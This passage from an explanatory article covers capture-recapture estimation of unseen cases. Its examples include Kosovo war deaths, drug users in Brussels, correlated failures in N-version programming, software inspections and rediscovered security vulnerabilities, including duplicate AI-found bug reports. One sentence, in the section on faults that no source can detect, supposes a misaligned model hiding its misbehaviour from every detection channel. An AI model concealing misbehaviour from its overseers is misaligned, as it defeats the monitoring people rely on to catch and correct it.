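The estimate assumed that the Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists of deaths in Kosovo were independent. Both organisations had interviewed people from similar parts of Kosovo, and neither had tried to include or exclude witnesses who had spoken to the other. The lists shared 108 deaths, while 1,420 were only on the Bar Association's and 577 only on Human Rights Watch's. The estimated number missing from both is 1,420 × 577 / 108, or about 7,586, for a total of 9,691. The other two lists contained 2,295 of the deaths missing from both.

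The sources may also not have been independent. Human Rights Watch had chosen where to work partly based on reports of abuses, so the deaths it recorded may have been more likely than others to come to the Bar Association's attention. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation, assuming more positive dependence each time.

| Dependence odds ratio | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
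|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,691 | 8,074 to 11,308 |
| 1.11 | 10,534 | 8,738 to 12,330 |
| 1.25 | 11,588 | 9,568 to 13,607 |
| 1.43 | 12,942 | 10,636 to 15,249 |

If the ratio was between 1 and 1.43, the estimated number of deaths is between about 8,100 and 15,200. The upper limit of 1.43 is a judgement, and a ratio of 2 would give about 17,300 deaths. Readers who disagree with the limit can use the table to see how much a different one would change the estimate.

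The original study of these lists made the conventional assumption that there is no highest-order interaction. This assumption gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths, with an interval of 5,304 to 28,579. With four lists, it is an assumption about ratios of odds ratios, and it is hard to think of anything an interviewer could know that would make it more or less believable. It also requires an odds ratio of about 2 between the Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists, which Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues consider too large to be likely.

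The assumption that two lists are independent can have more than one meaning. In *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024) propose assuming independence only among cases that all the other lists missed, after allowing for recorded characteristics such as age and location. Among the remaining cases, the two lists can be related in any way. The estimate of 373,200 for England uses this kind of assumption but doesn't allow for personal characteristics.

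Applying their assumption to Kosovo in the same simple way uses only the deaths missing from both the exhumation reports and the European organisation's list. Of these, 31 were on both of the remaining lists, 845 only on the Bar Association's and 306 only on Human Rights Watch's. The estimated number of deaths missing from all four lists is then 845 × 306 / 31, or about 8,341, which brings the total to 12,741. The earlier estimate of 9,691 treated the same two lists as independent for all deaths, while this one treats them as independent only for deaths that the other two lists missed. The higher total corresponds to an overall odds ratio of about 1.4, which is a good reason to extend the range at least that far.

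### Combining limits from several pairs

With three or more lists, limits on the dependence between each pair can narrow the range. Sun and colleagues applied this idea to people who inject drugs in Brussels. Between February and April 2019, three sources recorded 306 people: a fieldwork study in which participants recruited their acquaintances, two drug treatment centres, and a crisis shelter.

| Pair | In both | Only in first | Only in second | Total if independent | In neither, but on the third list |
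|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork and treatment | 51 | 118 | 116 | 553 | 21 |
| Fieldwork and shelter | 56 | 113 | 34 | 272 | 103 |
| Treatment and shelter | 40 | 127 | 50 | 376 | 89 |

The fieldwork and shelter lists can't have been independent, because the estimate based on them is 272 people, fewer than the 306 already known. If the lists were independent, about 69 people (113 × 34 / 56) would have been on neither, but the treatment centres alone recorded 103 such people. Apart from chance variation, the odds ratio between the two lists must therefore have been at least 103 / 69, or about 1.5.

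Sun and colleagues expected positive dependence between every pair of lists, partly because the fieldwork study had found its first participants through treatment centres and syringe exchanges. If each odds ratio was between 1 and 10, the fieldwork and treatment lists imply a total of at least 553. The fieldwork and shelter lists contain 203 people between them, so under the same assumption they imply a total of at most 203 + 10 × 68.6, or 889. The other limits are looser, so the range is 553 to 889. Allowing for chance variation in the counts widens it to 454 to 1,284 by one of their two methods, and 436 to 1,310 by the other.

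Stricter limits can produce misleadingly narrow intervals. If no odds ratio can exceed 3, the fieldwork and shelter lists imply a total of at most 409, but the fieldwork and treatment lists imply at least 553, so no total meets both conditions. Yet the second method's published 95 percent interval for these limits is 429 to 561, which looks much more precise than 436 to 1,310. It is narrow because hardly any total comes close to satisfying the contradictory limits. Before reporting such an interval, analysts should check that some total can satisfy every limit given the observed counts.

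Limits on the three-way interaction were less useful. Even when Sun and colleagues limited its effect on the odds ratios to about 10 percent, one method gave an interval of 493 to 2,057 and the other gave no upper limit. The calculation divides by the numbers of people on exactly two of the lists, which were only 13, 24 and 29, so chance variation in any of them can change the result a lot. Limits on pairs are also easier to justify, because someone who runs a treatment centre can say whether it sends people to the shelter.

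Sun and colleagues recommend that analysts report results for several sets of limits, explain which set they prefer and why, and include the estimates that assume independence. Other lists can help to set the lower limits, as they did in Brussels, but the upper limits have to come from knowledge of how the sources work or from outside evidence such as a survey. If nobody can defend an upper limit, the lists support only a minimum estimate. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend that analysts not publish a population estimate at all if they cannot justify any identifying assumption for their data.

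## When some cases are harder to detect than others

Two sources can be dependent even if they don't share information. If the same cases are easy for both to detect, those cases make up most of the overlap, and each source seems to detect a larger share of cases than it does.

Suppose a population contains 100 conspicuous cases and 100 hidden ones. Each of two sources detects a conspicuous case with probability 0.8 and a hidden one with probability 0.1, and neither influences the other. The average counts are:

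| | Conspicuous | Hidden | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In both** | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| **Only in 1** | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| **Only in 2** | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| **In neither** | 4 | 81 | 85 |

Each source lists 90 cases, and 65 cases are on both lists, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125. The true number is 200. The estimate implies that about 10 cases are on neither list, but there are 85, nearly all of them hidden. The odds ratio measuring dependence between the sources is 1 within each group and 8.8 for all cases together.

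A researcher could not detect this from the two lists alone. Each list included 72 percent of the cases on the other, which suggests a thorough search, but only 45 percent of all cases in the population.

### How much the variation matters

The same problem arises in software reliability. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee modelled programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. Some inputs are harder than others to process correctly, so every program is more likely to fail on them. An input corresponds to a case, and a program that fails on it corresponds to a source that misses the case.

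Let q be the probability that a source misses a particular case. Two equally good sources working separately both miss it with probability q². Averaging over all cases gives:

chance that both miss = (average q)² + variance of q

The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard to detect. In the example, q is 0.2 for half the cases and 0.9 for the other half, so its average is 0.55, and the square of the average is 0.3025. Each value of q is 0.35 from the average, so the variance is 0.35², or 0.1225. The squared average and the variance add up to 0.425, and 42.5 percent of the 200 cases is the 85 that both sources missed.

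The same reasoning gives the size of the error in the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. If p is the probability of detecting a case, then apart from chance variation:

estimate / N = 1 / [1 + (variance of p) / (average p)²]

Here this is 1 / (1 + 0.1225 / 0.2025), or 0.62, so the estimate is 38 percent too low. The error depends on how much the detection probabilities vary relative to their average. If both sources worked half as well, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.05, their lists would be half as long but the estimate would still be 125. Raising every probability in proportion therefore doesn't correct the error, but using a source that is better at finding the hidden cases in particular does help.

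### Programs that failed together

Eckhardt and Lee's result mattered because engineers were using separately written programs in safety systems. Two such programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, for example. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of a program, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Reliability calculations for such systems often assumed that the versions failed independently.

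Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

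Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs. They recorded a failure if a version crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But on some inputs as many as eight versions failed together. The average failure rate was 0.0007, so if failures had been independent, the chance of eight versions failing together at least once in a million tests would have been less than one in a trillion. They rejected independence in a statistical test at the 99 percent confidence level.

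Running several versions still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.00004 for a system of three versions, or 40 failures per million inputs. A single version failed on about 700 per million. If the versions had failed independently, a three-version system would have had only about 1.5 failures per million. Adding two versions therefore cut failures about 17-fold rather than nearly 500-fold.

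Many of the faults behind the shared failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, yet they took effect on the same inputs. Copying and identical mistakes therefore don't fully explain the shared failures. When asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

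The experiment caused a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the programmers were students using a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six versions, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

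Knight and Leveson replied that their versions had failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, since different faults can cause failures on the same input. The second reply is stronger, because the UCLA figure does not measure how often versions failed together. Knight and Leveson's best evidence came from a NASA experiment with 20 versions, which one of their critics had helped to run and whose results were also inconsistent with independence. The average failure rate in that experiment was 0.006 for a single version and 0.0002 for a system of three, and the second rate is about twice what would be expected if versions failed independently. The effect was much smaller than in the 1986 experiment, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the problem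 they had used.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that program versions fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) describes how the question has become topical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce.

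### Sources that cover different cases

Unequal detectability can also make an estimate too high if the cases that one source detects easily are hard for the other to detect. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (Das, Kennedy and Jewell, 2021) gives an example with two regions of equal population. People in region A have a 90 percent chance of being on list 1 and a 10 percent chance of being on list 2. In region B the chances are reversed.

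With 100 people in each region, the average counts are:

| | Region A | Region B | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **List 1** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **List 2** | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| **On both lists** | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| **On neither list** | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| **Lincoln-Petersen estimate** | 100 | 100 | 556 |

The combined estimate is 100 × 100 / 18, or 556, which is 2.8 times the true number. The lists missed only 18 people, but the formula implies that they missed 374. Each list covers half the population, but only 18 percent of the people on list 2 are also on list 1, because most people on list 2 live in region B, where list 1 includes few people.

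Eckhardt and Lee's formula also works here, with the covariance between the two sources' miss probabilities in place of the variance. The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for one source tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for the other. In this example it is −0.16, so the chance that both sources miss a person is 0.5² − 0.16, or 0.09.

### Grouping by a measured characteristic

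The last row of the table also shows the remedy, which is to make a separate estimate for each region and add them. Everyone in a region has the same chance of being on a given list, so both estimates are correct, and they total 200. This requires only that the lists are independent among people in the same region. Statisticians call this conditional independence given a covariate, which is a recorded characteristic such as region, age or date. *drpop* (Das and Kennedy, 2021) applies the idea to two hospitals. Patients usually attend the nearer one, so the hospitals' lists may be independent among people who live in the same place even if they are not independent overall.

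Grouping would also remove the bias in the earlier example, if the records showed which cases were conspicuous and which were hidden. The two estimates would be 80 × 80 / 64 and 10 × 10 / 1, or 100 each. But grouping leaves the least information about the cases that are hardest to detect. The estimate for the hidden group depends on a single shared case, and there is a 37 percent chance that the lists would share no hidden cases, in which case the Lincoln-Petersen formula would give no finite estimate.

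The problem grows with the number of characteristics, because combining characteristics such as age, place and date soon produces groups with almost nobody in them. Das and colleagues therefore use statistical models to estimate each person's chance of being on list 1, on list 2 and on both, given all the recorded characteristics. They use these estimates to calculate the chance that such a person would be on at least one list. If that chance is 0.91, as it is in both regions above, each listed person represents 1 / 0.91, or about 1.1, people in the population. Adding these figures for the 182 people on the lists gives 200.

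Errors in the models carry over into that total. Suppose a model underestimates the chance of being on both lists by 10 percent for everyone, while the other chances are correct. The simple calculation then overestimates the total by 11 percent. Das and colleagues propose a doubly robust estimator, which adds a correction based on who was actually on each list. In this example, the corrected total is only about 1 percent too low. Small errors in the separate models largely cancel out, so it is practical to use flexible machine-learning methods that are not very precise.

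These corrections cannot account for a characteristic that nobody recorded. In the first example, a population of about 125 cases, all with a 72 percent chance of detection by each source, would produce the same counts on average. The characteristic must also be known for every listed case and explain why some cases are harder to detect. Sorting drug users by age, for example, will not help much if the real difference is whether they have somewhere to live.

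### Estimates from cases seen once or twice

With more than two sources, the number of times each case was detected provides some information about unmeasured differences. If many cases appear on only one list, there are probably many more on none. In 1987 the statistician Anne Chao turned this idea into a lower bound. Let f1 be the number of cases that exactly one source detected and f2 the number that exactly two detected. Then:

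missing cell ≥ f1² / (2 × f2)

The bound is easiest to derive when there are many sources, each with a small chance of detecting any particular case. Suppose first that every case is equally detectable, and that the sources detect each one λ times on average. The Poisson formula then gives f1 = λ × the missing cell and 2 × f2 = λ × f1. The second equation gives λ = 2 × f2 / f1, and substituting this into the first shows that the missing cell is exactly f1² / (2 × f2).

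If detectability varies, 2 × f2 / f1 is the average λ among the cases seen once. The missed cases are harder to detect, so their average λ is lower. This means there must be more of them than the formula gives, so its result is a minimum.

When the number of sources, k, is small, the bound needs an extra factor of (k − 1) / k. With two lists of equal length, the bound then equals the Lincoln-Petersen figure for the missing cell. In the first example it is about 10, which is correct as a minimum but far below the true figure of 85. Without the factor, the formula gives twice as much and is no longer a true lower bound, because it would give twice the real size of the missing cell if all cases were equally detectable.

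The jackknife, which Burnham and Overton adapted to this problem in 1978, starts by asking how many cases would disappear from the combined list if one source had not existed. Leaving out each source in turn removes f1 / k cases on average. If the number of missed cases falls in proportion to 1 / k as sources are added, the missing cell is:

f1 × (k − 1) / k

More elaborate versions of the jackknife also use the number of cases seen twice, three times and so on. The jackknife extrapolates and doesn't give a lower bound, so its estimate can be too high. With two sources, it adds half the number of cases seen only once to the total number found, so the estimate can't exceed one and a half times that total.

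Both methods work better with more sources. If five sources search the population of 100 conspicuous and 100 hidden cases, each with the same detection probabilities as before, they detect 141 distinct cases on average. Of these, about 33 are on only one list and 12 are on exactly two.

| Method | Missing cell | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All cases equally detectable | 1 | 142 |
| Jackknife, simplest version | 27 | 168 |
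| Chao's lower bound, with the extra factor | 36 | 177 |
| True numbers | 59 | 200 |

A model that treats all cases as equally detectable implies that the search is almost complete. The other two methods show that it is not, but their estimates still leave out a large share of the undetected cases. If those cases were even harder to detect, fewer of them would be counted in f1 and f2, and the estimates would be further below the true number.

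### Cases that no source can detect

A case that no source can detect never appears on a list, so it doesn't affect the overlap, f1 or f2. Adding a thousand such cases to the population would leave every estimate unchanged. The estimated total therefore includes only cases that at least one source could have detected, and no formula can extend it to the others.

A blind spot does less harm when only one source has it than when both share it. Suppose there are 200 cases and source A can detect only half of them, each with probability 0.5, while source B can detect any of the 200 with probability 0.4. A lists 50 cases and B lists 80, with 20 in both, so the estimate is 50 × 80 / 20, or 200, which is correct. If B also could not detect the 100 cases that A cannot detect, it would list 40, still with 20 in both. The estimate would then be 50 × 40 / 20, or 100, which is half the true number.

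Grouping cases can reveal a kind that one source cannot detect, but only if the other source finds some of them. The method that Das and colleagues propose requires every kind of case to have some chance of being on both lists. If the records showed which 100 cases source A could not detect, no case in that group would ever be on both lists, so researchers could not make a separate estimate for it.

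Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their own experiment could have missed a fault in this way. If all 27 versions and the reference program had contained the same fault, they would all have given the same wrong answer, and the experiment would not have recorded a failure. Knight and Leveson thought this very unlikely, and such a fault would have strengthened their case against independence. But it would have made an estimate of the number of faults too low, with nothing in the results to show the error. An estimate would miss a misaligned model in the same way if the model concealed its misbehaviour from every detection channel.

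### Inspections with a known number of defects

Software inspections, in which each inspector is a source, are one of the few settings where researchers have compared these estimates with the true number of cases. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2000) used inspections by professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The documents were requirements for a cash machine, a parking garage and satellite ground software. The researchers had put 15 to 29 known defects from the original development back into each document.

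Six to eight people had inspected each document. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of a given size from them and calculated what each team would have estimated. Most estimates were too low, and those from small teams were much too low. The median errors for teams of two and three were:

| Method | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal defects and equal inspectors | −36% | −28% |
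| Equal defects, inspectors of different ability (Lincoln-Petersen with two) | −45% | −34% |
| Jackknife, which allows unequal defects | −52% | −28% |

The jackknife did worst with two inspectors, although its assumption about defects was the most realistic. Its estimate could not exceed one and a half times the number of defects the pair found, which helps explain the poor result. If they found only a third of the defects, the estimate could be at most half the true total. With four or more inspectors, the methods that allow for some defects being harder to detect had median errors of 5 to 16 percent. Allowing for differences in ability between inspectors improved the estimates little, perhaps because all the inspectors were experienced.

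Chao's method came closer to the true number on average but was less stable. It divides by f2, so it gives no answer if no defect was found by exactly two inspectors, and a very high one if f1 is large and f2 is 1. It failed in 13 percent of trials with fewer than four inspectors, compared with 0.5 percent for the jackknife. The Chao estimators also occasionally gave extreme estimates. The worst for a team of three was 15 times the true number. Briand and colleagues recommended using at least four inspectors, preferably with the jackknife.

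They also tried to correct small teams' estimates using the errors from earlier inspections. If past estimates had been half the true number, for example, they would double the next one. This brought the median error close to zero but did not make individual estimates reliable. With two inspectors, it multiplied the variance of the jackknife by 3.7. Estimates that had been far too low were still too low, while those with smaller errors became too high. The average error from past searches is a poor basis for correcting a new estimate when the mix of easy and hard cases changes between searches.

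El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, reached a more favourable conclusion from simulated inspections of a document with 30 defects. They varied the ability of the inspectors and the share of hard defects across 48 conditions, with 1,000 inspections in each. In three of these conditions, each inspector had a 72 percent chance of finding an easy defect and an 8 percent chance of finding a hard one, and Chapman's estimator gave these results:

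| Easy defects | Hard defects | Average number found | Median estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 28 | 30 | 0% |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 22 | −27% |
| 10 | 20 | 12 | 14 | −53% |

The earlier formula for the Lincoln-Petersen error gives −26 and −51 percent for the last two rows, so unequal detectability accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. In both rows the estimate is only about two defects above the number found, although 10 defects remained undetected in one document and 18 in the other.

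El-Emam and Laitenberger nevertheless recommended Chapman's estimator for deciding whether to inspect a document again. It always produced an estimate, and using it usually led to better decisions than the common practice of never reinspecting. An estimate can be wrong and still lead to the right decision. But suppose the rule was to reinspect whenever a team had found less than 57 percent of the defects. In the document with 20 hard defects, inspectors had found only about 41 percent on average, yet the estimate led to the right decision in just 2 percent of the simulated inspections. The 45 percent shortfall in the real NASA inspections is closer to the result for this document than to the one for mostly easy defects, which is a reason to prefer the warning from Briand and colleagues against relying on two inspectors.

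Another approach is to separate easy defects from hard ones after the inspection. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam tried this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, using a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar errors. According to Briand and colleagues, making one estimate for errors that more than 40 percent of readers had found and another for the rest reduced the underestimate but did not eliminate it. Putting the errors that only one reader had found in a separate class made the estimate too high. These classes are based on how often readers found each error, not on a characteristic known beforehand, so the estimate depends heavily on where the analyst sets the cutoff.

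The review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that, by 2004, most studies comparing the methods for inspections recommended the jackknife. It also found that most of the research had evaluated the methods, and that the field still needed experience applying them.

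## What rediscovered vulnerabilities say about the undiscovered ones

Software vendors often record who reported each security flaw, and those records can serve as lists, just as inspectors' notes can. Suppose one party holds 200 vulnerabilities. Over the next year a second party reports 150 in the same software, and 20 of them are among the first party's 200. The rediscovery rate is 20 / 200, or 10 percent. If the two parties searched independently, the second had about a 10 percent chance of finding any given vulnerability, so its 150 finds imply a total of 150 / 0.10, or 1,500. This is the Lincoln-Petersen calculation, 200 × 150 / 20, with the steps in a different order.

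The same 20 matches can produce other rates. They make up 13 percent of the second party's finds, which estimates the first party's detection probability, and 6 percent of the 330 distinct vulnerabilities that either party found. The 6 percent figure isn't either party's detection probability, and dividing 150 by it would give a total of about 2,500 instead of 1,500. Published rediscovery rates use different denominators, so readers need to check the denominator before using a rate to estimate a total.

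### Duplicate reports for browsers and phones

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for duplicates in 2,679 vulnerability records from four software projects. They report the third kind of rate, the share of all recorded vulnerabilities that have at least one duplicate.

| Software | Period | Records | With a duplicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
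| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

A record counted as a duplicate if the project had credited two parties with finding the flaw independently, or had merged reports from two different people. Each flaw counted once, however many duplicates it had. Herr and colleagues kept only flaws of high or critical severity, except for OpenSSL, where they included medium ones. Leaving out less severe flaws probably lowers the rates. The bug bounty company Bugcrowd told them that 17 percent of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28 and 26 percent in the next two tiers.

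The Chrome figure changed a lot during 2017. In July, Herr presented a rate of 6.2 percent (108 duplicates among 1,739 records) in slides shared with Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. The October revision gives 10.8 percent and describes this as about 3 points lower than the figure in the original July paper. That would put the July paper's figure near 14 percent, so the 6.2 percent was probably an interim count.

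Herr and colleagues had at first mistakenly relied on the duplicate labels in Chrome's bug tracker, which marks reports as duplicates for several reasons. Some duplicates were flaws reported twice by the same person or by ClusterFuzz, Google's system for feeding junk data to Chrome until it crashes. For the revision, they checked each duplicate by hand and required reports from two different parties, though ClusterFuzz and an outside researcher could still count as two. They also limited the sample to flaws in Chrome's stable release and gained access to previously closed records. One flaw had two apparent duplicates from different people, but they rejected both because the first concerned other software and nobody could reproduce the second.

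### A private collection compared with public reports

Ablon and Bogart (2017) used a different kind of list in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report. A company they call BUSBY, which sells ways of exploiting secret vulnerabilities, gave them data on 207 exploits it had collected between 2002 and 2016. They calculated the share of the vulnerabilities that had since become public, which they called the collision rate.

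The rediscovery rate depends heavily on the time allowed. It was about 40 percent over the full 14 years. But a holder of secret vulnerabilities would regularly discard any that had become public, so Ablon and Bogart also divided the data into shorter periods and removed the public ones after each period. In the median 365-day period, 5.76 percent of the remaining vulnerabilities became public, and in the median 90-day period, 0.87 percent did. Herr and colleagues found that 9.5 percent of Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of Android flaws had a duplicate within three months.

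A collision rate can be turned into a total only if the count of public finds covers the same products and the same period. If outsiders had reported 300 vulnerabilities in BUSBY's target products in a year, the annual rate would imply about 5,200 in all. Dividing those 300 by the 14-year rate of 40 percent would give 750, which is meaningless because the periods don't match. The 40 percent also needs a small correction, because BUSBY itself had disclosed 8 of the 83 vulnerabilities that became public, so outsiders accounted for 75 of the 207, or 36 percent.

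Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how RAND calculated its annual figure. A median across periods gives little weight to years with many rediscoveries, and each period's collection includes vulnerabilities that had already survived for years. Ablon and Bogart traced 127 vulnerabilities from the date BUSBY found them, and a quarter had become public within 1.51 years. At a steady pace, that is about 17 percent in the first year, three times RAND's 5.76 percent. The 127 exclude vulnerabilities of uncertain status and those that vendors had accidentally removed when rewriting code, so 17 percent is too high for the whole collection. But it suggests that the studies disagree less than 5.76 and 12.7 percent imply.

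The rest of the gap reflects who was searching and what they were looking for. Herr and colleagues compared people who all report flaws to the vendor, often for a reward. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws they could exploit, and about 60 percent of these flaws were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. Ablon and Bogart add that automated testing with random data tends to find different flaws than a person reading code does.

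Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that RAND had chosen the wrong second population. Critics of governments keeping vulnerabilities secret fear that a rival government or a criminal group will find the same ones, and such groups don't publish what they find. Healey told The Intercept that RAND should have compared BUSBY's collection with those of other exploit sellers. The collision rate estimates the detection probability of public researchers, not that of a second company looking for the same kinds of flaw with the same methods, which could well be higher. Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits, made the opposite complaint about Herr and colleagues, that duplicates in bounty programmes are not representative of the vulnerabilities attackers use. Both objections are sound, and the overlap between two secret collections remains unmeasured.

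### How many flaws in Chrome did nobody report?

Chao's lower bound can be applied to Chrome's records because it requires only the number of flaws with one finder and the number with two. The Lincoln-Petersen formula doesn't fit because the records don't sort finders into two fixed groups. In the July counts, 1,631 of the 1,739 flaws had one finder. Treating the other 108 as found exactly twice gives a lower bound of 1,631² / (2 × 108), or about 12,300 undiscovered flaws.

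| Chrome counts | One finder | Two finders | Unseen, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| July slides | 1,631 | 108 | 12,300 |
| October revision | 1,603 | 195 | 6,600 |
| October revision, allowing for three or more finders | 1,603 | 156 | 8,200 |

The revised definition cuts the bound almost in half, although the number of records barely changed. The last row also uses the revision's finding that about 20 percent of the Chrome flaws with duplicates had more than one duplicate. That leaves only about 156 flaws with exactly two finders, which raises the bound again. At the original paper's rate of roughly 14 percent, 1,798 records would give a bound of about 4,700. The bound therefore ranges from about 4,700 to 12,300 depending on what counts as a duplicate, and this range doesn't include uncertainty about the method itself.

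That doubt is serious, because the bound assumes that a flaw can be found again after its first discovery. A vendor that learns of a flaw fixes it, and people then stop reporting it. Herr and colleagues could observe duplicates only between the first report and the public fix, a period that a person affiliated with OpenSSL put at as little as seven days for open-source projects.

Fixing flaws soon after they are reported can make Chao's formula greatly overestimate how many remain unseen. Suppose a program has 1,000 equally detectable flaws and independent researchers find each one once every five years on average. If nobody fixed anything, then after five years about 368 flaws would have no reports, 368 would have one and 184 would have two. The formula gives 368² / (2 × 184), or 368 unseen flaws, which is correct. Now suppose the vendor fixes each flaw two months after the first report.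 Researchers still find about 632 flaws, but only about 21 get a second report before the fix, leaving 611 with one. The formula then gives 611² / (2 × 21), or about 8,900 unseen flaws, which is 24 times the true number.

So the figures for Chrome are not minimums, even though they come from a formula for a lower bound. Chrome also changed constantly over the nine years, and new code brought new flaws, so no single population of flaws existed for the whole period.

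Missing records also make the estimate too high. Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in OpenSSL for more than two years, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta. If Heartbleed is one of the 57 OpenSSL records, counting its second finder would raise the number of duplicates from 2 to 3 and lower Chao's bound from about 760 to about 490. Employees of Cisco, Apple and other organisations also told Herr and colleagues that flaws their own staff had found and fixed might never enter the records. However, some people collect extra rewards by reporting one flaw under several names, which creates false duplicates and makes the estimate too low.

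Shared habits bias the estimate downwards. When well-known researchers publish several flaws in one component, others start looking there too. Herr and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's malware scanner, where a run of flaws published by Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich would have led most observers to expect more. They also count two people who use the same testing tool as independent finders. This suits their purpose, since a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret needs to know whether an enemy will find it by any means. But it makes a population estimate too low, because two people with the same tool find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Fixes and missing records bias the estimate upwards, and nobody has measured the upward or downward bias well enough to say which is larger.

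### What a low rate can mean

Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for a low collision rate, and both may be true. Vulnerabilities may be so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, or they may be very hard to find. Either explanation gives a government a reason to keep a vulnerability secret. If vulnerabilities are plentiful, fixing one protects users only a little, and if they are hard to find, an enemy is unlikely to find the same one.

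The two explanations lead to opposite estimates of the total. If one program has 10,000 flaws and each team has time to find 100, and another has 200 flaws so obscure that each team finds 2, the rediscovery rate is 1 percent in both. Dividing the number of flaws each team finds by that rate gives the total for each program (100 / 0.01 = 10,000 and 2 / 0.01 = 200), but readers can't do this if a report gives only the rate.

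Even the counts are not enough if the teams specialise. Like the two lists that each covered mainly one region, a team expert in memory errors and a team expert in password checks will find few of the same flaws, even if together they have found nearly all of them.

### Many searchers with the same AI models

Since 2025, language models have made it easy to search code for vulnerabilities, and duplicate reports have become common. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, most of them correct. He now saw duplicate reports from different people every day, which "never happened before". Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another kernel maintainer, saw different groups report the same issue within the few days it takes to merge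 a fix.

The best available figure is a rough estimate by Bagnall (2026), in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are reported more than once. Another contributor to the same discussion had sent about a dozen bugs to one major project without hearing that any was a duplicate. If a third of that project's bugs had duplicates, the chance that none of 12 bugs had one would be less than 1 percent. The rate therefore probably varies between projects, unless this project had not told the reporter about duplicates.

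Taken at face value, the Samba figure suggests a thorough search. Of every 30 valid bugs found, 20 would have one finder and 10 would have two, so by Chao's bound at least 20² / (2 × 10) = 20 more would remain unseen. Searchers would have found at most 60 percent of the total, compared with 21 percent for Chrome in the October counts.

But the people who handle the reports attribute the duplicates to shared tools. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools" (quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026). *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, now tells people reporting bugs to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Referral probably doesn't explain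 the duplicates, because the reports went to a private list where, as Tom's Hardware noted in its coverage of Torvalds's complaint, nobody could see what others had submitted.

The timing is also evidence that searchers don't find bugs independently at a steady rate. Suppose a second searcher finds a third of bugs during the month it takes to fix them. If that rate were constant, someone would have found 99 percent of bugs within a year of their entering the code. Bugs that went undetected for years must therefore have become easy to find quite suddenly, for instance when a new model came out.

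When everyone searches with the same model, they all have the same blind spots. The overlap between their findings can then help estimate how many vulnerabilities that model can detect, but not how many it can't.

### Tests on vulnerabilities already on record

Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) ran ten small or inexpensive models on code containing 95 real vulnerabilities, which their company, AISLE, had found earlier with its AI-based analyser. Each model made four passes, and a finding counted only if it identified the same flaw in the same code, with the same cause and effect. In the runs where the models first prepared a security briefing on the code, the best model found 65 and the weakest 38. All ten models found the same 21 vulnerabilities and missed the same 11.

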